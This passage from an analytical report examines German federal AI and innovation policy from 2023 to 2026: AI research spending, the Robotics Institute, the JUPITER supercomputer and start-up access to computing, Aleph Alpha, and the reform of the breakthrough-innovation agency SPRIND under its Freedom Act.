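The KI Bundesverband objected most strongly that nobody outside the ministry could check what the 1.6 billion euros covered. The BMBF had published yearly totals without a breakdown by measure, and the association suspected that it was counting projects with only a loose connection to AI. One of the few measures with a published amount was the support for the six AI competence centres, at 61 million euros a year. The totals rose sharply, but without a breakdown it is unclear how much of the increase went to new AI research and how much came from relabelling existing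 projects. In the second round of questions, Petra Sitte asked what investment the ministry planned for 2024 and 2025. Brandenburg gave no figures in his reply.

Christmann's figure of one billion euros was roughly correct. In August 2023 the KI Bundesverband (2023) put actual spending on the AI strategy at 1.28 billion euros up to May of that year, out of the five billion promised. But the comparison was only half fair as an attack on the previous government, because the five billion were meant to last until 2025 and her own coalition had been in charge of spending them for almost a year and a half by May 2023. The Greens also changed their account, and by June 2024 they were telling the committee that half of the five billion had gone into the strategy, according to the Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (2024). They may have meant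 money allocated, not spent.

In the same committee report, the opposition complained that the government planned to cut AI funding by almost a quarter. The complaint concerned the federal budget as a whole, so it is compatible with the research ministry's growth. It also supports the association's main criticism, that one ministry's plan could not make up for other ministries moving in the opposite direction.

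### Robotics and the research data law

Brandenburg presented the robotics plan immediately after the debate on AI. He said Olaf Scholz's chancellery had asked for closer coordination of the ministries' robotics work after a discussion in the chancellor's council on the future. The main new element was the Robotics Institute Germany, a network of existing research sites that would give foreign partners a single point of contact. Research institutions would apply as a group and propose their own structure, and international experts would help assess the bids. The ministry wanted to choose the winner by mid-2024 and fund it for four years.

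Alexander Föhr of the CDU/CSU doubted that a decentralised institute could be Germany's answer to MIT or Stanford, and noted that South Korea had 931 robots per 10,000 employees while Germany had 371. Brandenburg admitted that the gap was large. He said robots had spread fastest in big factories, whereas Germany's economy relied heavily on medium-sized companies. Newer robots, he added, could switch between tasks more easily and would suit smaller firms. Michael Kaufmann of the AfD said the institute was the only new thing in the plan, and even that was a merger of existing research. Sitte found no indication of how the ministry would pay for it all.

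Brandenburg said the ministry did not lack interest in new programmes, but that it was "a bit difficult" at the moment. Two weeks earlier, the Federal Constitutional Court had struck down a 60-billion-euro federal budget manoeuvre.

The institute started in 2024, led by the Technical University of Munich. In the Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Technologie-Roadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the next government named it as a partner in making Germany a leading market for industrial AI by 2030, and announced an "AI robotics booster" to turn research into finished products and bring them into wide use. The institute has survived a change of government, but that is little evidence of whether Germany is catching up with South Korea.

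The research data law fared worse. Jarzombek complained that little had happened since a consultation in early 2023. Brandenburg replied that the consultation had produced a lot of material and that the law had to fit with other laws, especially those on health data. He promised a paper on the law's main points for early 2024. The ministry published one, but the coalition collapsed before it could pass the law.

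In December 2025 the Bundesregierung (2025) still described the law as planned. It was supposed to regulate how researchers use sensitive and personal data held by public bodies, and would contain no special rule on data for AI. Such a law could help AI researchers, who need the same data as other researchers. But two years after Brandenburg had offered the state as a supplier of data, the state still lacked one of the main legal tools for supplying it.

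### JUPITER and computing for start-ups

In a motion of September 2023, the CDU/CSU asked the government to expand Germany's supercomputers for AI, reserve resources for start-ups and act as an early customer. Brandenburg wanted much the same, and the FDP's main objection was that the motion contained nothing new. The SPD asked how the CDU/CSU would pay for it, a reasonable question since the CDU/CSU had asked only for what the existing budget allowed. The committee rejected the motion in June 2024 with the votes of the coalition, the Left and the BSW, a party that had split from the Left.

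The hearing on the motion was more useful than the vote because the experts tested an assumption that both sides shared. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024), Boris Hollas of the Dresden University of Applied Sciences said research supercomputers could train medium-sized models, but a very large language model would occupy them for weeks, and doctoral students could not continue their work. He preferred a separate computer built for AI. He also doubted that a research institution could offer the services companies needed in addition to raw computing power, and said commercial cloud providers did this better.

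Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt called the coming machine in Jülich wonderful, but said AI models should not have to compete with weather models for time on it. His own centre had used research ministry money to build a computer with about 700 graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models. He compared this with 10,000 at Meta, which understated the gap, as Meta had announced that it would own around 350,000 of Nvidia's leading chips by the end of that year.

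JUPITER was due to start in the last quarter of 2024. Chancellor Friedrich Merz inaugurated it in September 2025, and it became the first European computer to perform a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations per second at full scientific precision. Its size allows a rough check of Hollas's warning. It has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, each capable of around 10¹⁵ calculations per second at the lower precision common in AI training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that maximum, the whole machine manages about 10¹⁹ per second:

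10²⁵ calculations ÷ 10¹⁹ per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

Training a model at the AI Act's compute threshold would therefore shut every other user out of JUPITER for almost two weeks, and training one ten times as demanding would do so for nearly four months. These figures exclude the failed runs and experiments that come before the final run. JUPITER is large enough for serious AI research and for many start-ups with smaller models, but it cannot also meet the training needs of a German competitor to OpenAI. The better management Brandenburg proposed would reduce the waste, but these users would still compete for computing time.

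Start-ups now have a more formal route to the machine through the JUPITER AI Factory, one of several EU-backed centres that offer smaller companies computing time and advice. When the Greens asked in 2025 how the government helped AI start-ups get data and computing power, the government cited venture capital and SPRIND's competitions but did not mention computing power. Elsewhere in the same answer, it described the AI Factories in Jülich and Stuttgart as planned.

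The 2026 roadmap goes further than Brandenburg's offer. New computers in Munich and Stuttgart are due to start in 2027, and the government wants companies to be able to use them commercially too. It is counting on an "AI gigafactory", a much bigger data centre financed mostly by private investors, to handle the largest jobs from 2028.

### Aleph Alpha and the High-Tech Agenda

In November 2023 politicians from several parties put their hopes in Aleph Alpha, which had just announced around 500 million euros in investment. Christmann took this as proof that Germany was attractive for AI. Jarzombek was equally pleased, but said the investment had nothing to do with the government. He said the Schwarz Group, one of the investors and the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, was also putting two billion euros into AI in Heilbronn.

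Brandenburg had visited the Schwarz Group the Friday before the meeting and asked how his ministry could help. The company wanted a broad supply of trained people. He told the committee he preferred projects with private partners, partly because public money was short and partly because purely state-run projects had often ended up without customers.

Aleph Alpha is a difficult case for that idea. It had private backers and a public customer, Baden-Württemberg's administration, which used its assistant F13. But it could not keep pace with its American competitors, whose spending on training far exceeded what Aleph Alpha earned from customers. In 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that a European language model alone was not enough of a business, and the company shifted to software that helps authorities and firms use AI models, including other developers' models.

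In the 2023 plan, the BMBF wanted Germany to become one of the leading developers of large generative models. In the 2026 roadmap, access to a powerful German foundation model is still a goal for 2027, and a share in one of the world's leading models is a goal for 2030.

Companies' use of AI has developed much better, rising in Bitkom's surveys from 15 percent to 20 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. Little of this growth can be credited to the action plan, because some of its new projects were only starting in 2025, while cheap and capable tools from abroad were available to everyone. The growth supports Brandenburg's optimism about the undecided companies, but it also means that more German firms rely on foreign suppliers, which he wanted to make less necessary.

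The High-Tech Agenda, the Merz government's technology programme, addresses some of the criticism of 2023. Its roadmap involves several ministries and the states, and it sets targets that people can check. By 2029, more than half of small and medium-sized manufacturers should use AI in their core processes. By 2030, Germany should have 4,000 AI start-ups, four times as many as in 2025, and AI should account for a tenth of economic output. The last target will be difficult to measure because the roadmap does not define "AI-based" output.

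The agenda also takes up the idea that the state should buy AI from German and European companies. The new digital ministry shares responsibility for this, and Jarzombek has been a Parliamentary State Secretary there since May 2025. He now has the chance to do what he accused Brandenburg's government of only announcing. As before, every federal measure is subject to the available budget, according to a footnote in the roadmap.

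## Breakthrough innovation and the SPRIND agency

The AI Action Plan mostly supported research through grants, professorships and computing centres. For riskier ideas, the federal government owns SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation in Leipzig. The company looks for projects that could replace existing products or solve a major technical, social or environmental problem, and pays for their development until private investors are willing to take over. Brandenburg kept his seat on its supervisory board until 1 March 2025.

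### Why Germany founded it

German companies are good at improving what they already make, but in the 2010s many politicians and researchers worried that entirely new products came from elsewhere. In February 2018 acatech, the national academy of engineering, proposed an agency with unusual independence from politics and a budget that would rise within five years to as much as 700 million euros a year.

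The FDP tabled a motion for such an agency that June (Sattelberger, Beer and colleagues, 2018), and both Brandenburgs signed it. The signatories' model was DARPA, the US military research agency that helped lay the foundations of the internet and GPS. According to the Bundestag's committee report, they wanted 20 million euros in the first year and 500 million a year after three to five years. About 50 programme managers would run projects, and politicians would keep an "absolute distance". The motion listed AI first among the technologies in which the agency should produce world-leading innovations.

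By the time the committee voted in November 2018, the cabinet had already decided to found an agency, with 151 million euros for 2019 to 2022. The FDP group scaled DARPA's budget down to Germany's size and concluded that Germany would need about 850 million a year to come close. The CDU/CSU replied that even 500 million, though desirable, was unaffordable, but conceded that the complaint that Germany was 15 years late was "not entirely wrong". Only the FDP voted for the motion.

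Brandenburg played a small part in this. Sattelberger was the FDP's rapporteur and spoke for the party when the full parliament debated the motion on 19 November 2020 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht*, 2020). The motions on that day's agenda with Brandenburg as first signatory were about holography and the lessons of BioNTech's success with its Covid vaccine.

### How a project got its money before 2024

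The cabinet had promised SPRIND money it could carry over from year to year and freedom to pay staff what the work required. In October 2018 the Federal Audit Office objected, calling for repayable funding for projects close to the market and opposing a special fund outside the regular budget. The ministries followed its advice, according to *Sachverständigenanhörung im Ausschuss für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung*, a written statement to parliament by SPRIND's director, Laguna de la Vera (2023). He later recalled that when he asked the research ministry in January 2020 to return to the cabinet's decision, it told him he could either spend two or three years going through parliament or work with what he had.

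Take a hypothetical university team with a chip that runs AI models on far less electricity, which needs 20 million euros over five years. Under the old rules, it would have gone through these steps:

1. The team submits its idea. By November 2023 SPRIND had looked through more than 1,300 submissions.
2. SPRIND gives the team a validation contract, which pays for answers to specific questions, such as whether the chip stays accurate when it heats up. About 60 projects had got this far.
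3. If the answers are good and the supervisory board agrees, SPRIND founds a limited company for the project and owns all of it.
4. SPRIND asks the ministries for a repayable loan for the new company. Each of the 13 subsidiaries founded by then was to receive between 20 and 80 million euros over five years.
5. The company hires the team, but normally cannot pay people more than comparable federal employees earn.

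The state was lending to a company it wholly owned, so the loan was less prudent than it looked. If the chip failed, nobody would repay the money. Even if it worked, repayment would mostly move public money from one account to another. The inventors owned no shares, and a private investor could not simply buy in. Laguna told parliament that every large project became a company, but SPRIND had been unable to raise private capital for them.

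SPRIND avoided this problem in its competitions, which it calls "challenges". It buys research from the competing teams under a procurement procedure for products not yet on the market, so it does not have to found a company for each team.

Bettina Stark-Watzinger, Brandenburg's minister, introduced the SPRIND Freedom Act in the Bundestag on 12 October 2023, saying of the old system that nobody can jump or sprint with lead on their feet. The Bundestag passed the act on 17 November, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetzesbeschluss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2023). It took effect on 30 December.

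### The same project under the Freedom Act

The *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2023) lets SPRIND award grants in its own name, lend money and buy shares. A team it funds can now found its own company and keep control of it. For example, SPRIND might start with a grant of 2 million euros for a prototype. If the prototype works, SPRIND could offer a convertible loan, which it can later exchange for shares, or invest directly alongside others.

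Suppose investors value a company at 20 million euros and put in another 20 million, including 6 million from SPRIND. The company is then worth 40 million, and SPRIND owns 6/40, or 15 percent. SPRIND needs no government approval because its stake is below the 25 percent limit. With 12 million it would own 30 percent, and the finance ministry would have to agree. If the ministry does not object within four weeks of receiving a complete application, its consent is legally assumed. If it objects, it has three months from the same date to decide.

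If a buyer later pays 100 million euros for the company, SPRIND's 15 percent brings in 15 million. Half of that, 7.5 million, should go back into funding for breakthrough innovation. The project has cost the federal government 8 million, leaving a surplus of 7 million. The government may also assign that surplus to SPRIND to manage itself, so the money does not lapse at the end of the year. SPRIND can receive up to 30 percent of its regular project funding on the same terms.

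The company can also compete more easily for engineers. Where there are compelling reasons, SPRIND can exempt itself, its subsidiaries and the companies it part-owns from the federal pay limit. For private companies that receive grants or certain other support, the exemption covers the first five years.

### The hearing of 8 November 2023

Nobody at the research committee's hearing wanted to keep the old system, but most of the experts thought the government's bill was too timid, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 58. Sitzung* (2023). Uwe Cantner, who chaired the government's expert commission on research and innovation, wanted to abolish the research ministry's power to supervise the substance of SPRIND's work because the supervisory board already supervised it. He called the state's half of the proceeds a second tax and argued that the state would gain more from the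 industries that a successful invention created.

Michael Bruno Klein, who represented an association of industrial research organisations, proposed giving Laguna complete freedom for ten years and then counting the results. Franziska Teubert of the German Startups Association objected that a three-month wait would rule SPRIND out of almost any investment.

Rainer Kattel of University College London supported the bill but asked how SPRIND would account for its greater freedom. He wanted to tie the agency to the "missions" in the government's research strategy and judge it by whether its investments changed whole fields, such as energy or health. Petra Sitte of the Left did not want parliament to give up its say over money returned from successful projects. Oliver Kaczmarek of the SPD said freedom was not an end in itself, and doubted that the ministry's supervision was the decisive question.

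Both camps agreed that profit was a poor measure of success. They differed over who should decide what counts as a public benefit, and when. Klein thought politicians already had enough programmes for setting topics and should not set them for SPRIND. Kattel thought that without public goals, any evaluation would revert to measuring profit.

Kattel had the better argument about evaluation, because a ten-year experiment needs a standard of success before it starts. But his proposed standard has a weakness. Ralf Lindner of the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, which was evaluating SPRIND, pointed out that the missions need technology already on the market. Breakthroughs often take ten to fifteen years.

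Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU supported Cantner's demands but asked how to measure success. Laguna suggested counting how much private money each public euro attracted, and said a factor of 20 in ten years would be a success. This ratio is easy to measure but can reward the wrong choices, because a project that attracts 20 private euros for every public one might have found investors anyway.

Parliament then gave the critics some of what they wanted, mainly on speed and pay:

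| Issue | Government's bill | Critics' demand | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry's decision on stakes above 25 percent | three months; no deadline above 10 million euros | about four weeks | four weeks, or three months if it objects |
| Research ministry's supervision of substance | limited to procedures and economical work | none | limited to procedures and economical work |
| Funds SPRIND can manage across years | 30 percent | more | 30 percent |
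| SPRIND's share of proceeds | half | all or nearly all | half, with possible access to surpluses |
| Pay exemption for private companies with grants | unclear | clear rule, no time limit | five years |

In *Mehr Freiheiten und Verantwortung für die Agentur für Sprunginnovationen*, the SPD's rapporteur, Mann (2023), said his group had also written into the Act the aims of creating value in Germany and Europe and protecting the resulting intellectual property. In a statement that was not Brandenburg's own, the FDP-Fraktion (2023) praised the Act as freeing SPRIND from superfluous bureaucracy.

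### Brandenburg as transfer commissioner

Brandenburg took over the transfer brief from Sattelberger, with the title of Commissioner for Research Transfer and Spin-offs. According to the BMBF's profile of him, he coordinated this work with other ministries and was the main contact for universities, research institutes and smaller companies. He was also responsible for setting up a second agency, the German Agency for Transfer and Innovation (DATI), to bring applied research into wider use. At the hearing, Klein reminded a "Herr Brandenburg" of a chart about DATI with a promise of responsibility and room for manoeuvre, and asked for the same for SPRIND. Klein was probably addressing Mario Brandenburg, but the minutes give no first name and record no reply.

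In an interview with the higher-education magazine DUZ (2022), Brandenburg said most innovations fail at the leap to broad relevance. He thought this would change only if people stopped separating basic research from its application. The Freedom Act was based on a different diagnosis and mainly dealt with how SPRIND could spend money.

In *Research outcomes have to be put into practice*, a June 2024 interview by Lüber (2024), Brandenburg spoke about SPRIND and singled out IP Transfer 3.0. In this pilot project, SPRIND uses ministry money to test easier ways for spin-offs to obtain the rights to inventions made at their universities. SPRIND's paper *Gesucht* proposed that research institutions hand over the rights in return for a "virtual" stake, a contractual claim to part of the company's later value without actual shares. A university with a 5 percent virtual stake might receive 1 million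 euros if the company sold for 20 million, but the founders would not have to pay for the patent while they were short of cash.

This addressed a problem that others confirmed. Raoul Klingner of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's largest organisation for applied research, told the hearing that it had to license its inventions at market prices, even when it would have preferred to release them to young companies with little money. Brandenburg's evidence for DATI was weaker. He cited a pilot programme that drew almost 3,000 proposals for fast transfer projects and nearly 500 for innovation communities. That shows strong demand for funding, but not that the funding gets more inventions into use.

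### The supervisory board's paper of 2024

Brandenburg helped supervise SPRIND through both the ministry and the agency's board. The board's ten members included four serving politicians, one each from the SPD, the CDU/CSU, the Greens and the FDP, and an official from the finance ministry. The others came from business and science.

The board met in early 2024 to agree on a strategy, which SPRIND published as a joint statement, so none of its positions can be attributed to Brandenburg alone. The members wanted SPRIND to choose its projects and competition topics without political interference, and to seek the highest "social rate of return", meaning benefits to the whole economy such as jobs, lower social costs and technological independence. They also wanted SPRIND to withdraw from a funding round if private investors could cover it. This helps guard against the weakness in Laguna's measure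 by giving SPRIND a reason to stay out of deals that would happen without it.

The board also set out how the ministry would use the supervisory power that Cantner had wanted to abolish. The ministry would normally intervene only if the board itself or an outside body, such as the Federal Audit Office, objected to SPRIND's practice. The critics got more of what they wanted in practice than the text of the Act suggests. The arrangement relies heavily on the board, half of whose members came from parliament or the ministries.

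The members expected failures to come before successes and wanted SPRIND to explain this to the public. They also called for a larger budget and pointed to American agencies that each manage more than a billion dollars a year.

### SPRIND's record and what it means for AI

SPRIND began using its new powers quickly, and the Act changed how it funds projects, as the Act's supporters had promised. The agency founded five subsidiaries in 2023 but only one in 2024. According to SPRIND's *Corporate Governance Bericht 2024* (2025), it had made ten other large investments by 31 March 2025, a month after Brandenburg left the board. These were five convertible loans, four grants and a shareholding in the nuclear fusion company Marvel Fusion.

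SPRIND's choice of projects is harder to judge. In 2023 it expected to spend about 170 million euros on projects and 7 million on selecting and supporting them. Laguna called this ratio unique in German research funding, but low overheads are weak evidence of the projects' quality. The Act required an evaluation of SPRIND's funding by the end of 2024 and one of the ministry's supervision by 31 January 2026. If breakthroughs take ten to fifteen years, as Lindner estimated, even the earliest projects are still too young to judge.

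The evidence on AI is even more limited. SPRIND's large investments up to March 2025 went to fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials, not to developers of large AI models. Competitions are SPRIND's other main tool. The board counted eight by January 2024, but its paper does not list their topics or winners.

Brandenburg did not mention AI in the 2024 interview. The hope that a freer agency would make Germany a leader in AI comes mainly from the FDP motion he co-signed in 2018. Faster decisions could help a small team with a new chip or training method, which might otherwise run out of money while waiting. They would help less with a company's attempt to match the largest American models, because its main problem would be the cost of computing. Hacker cited a cost of 60 million euros for a model well below the AI Act's compute threshold. SPRIND's entire project spending in 2023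 would have paid for fewer than three such models.
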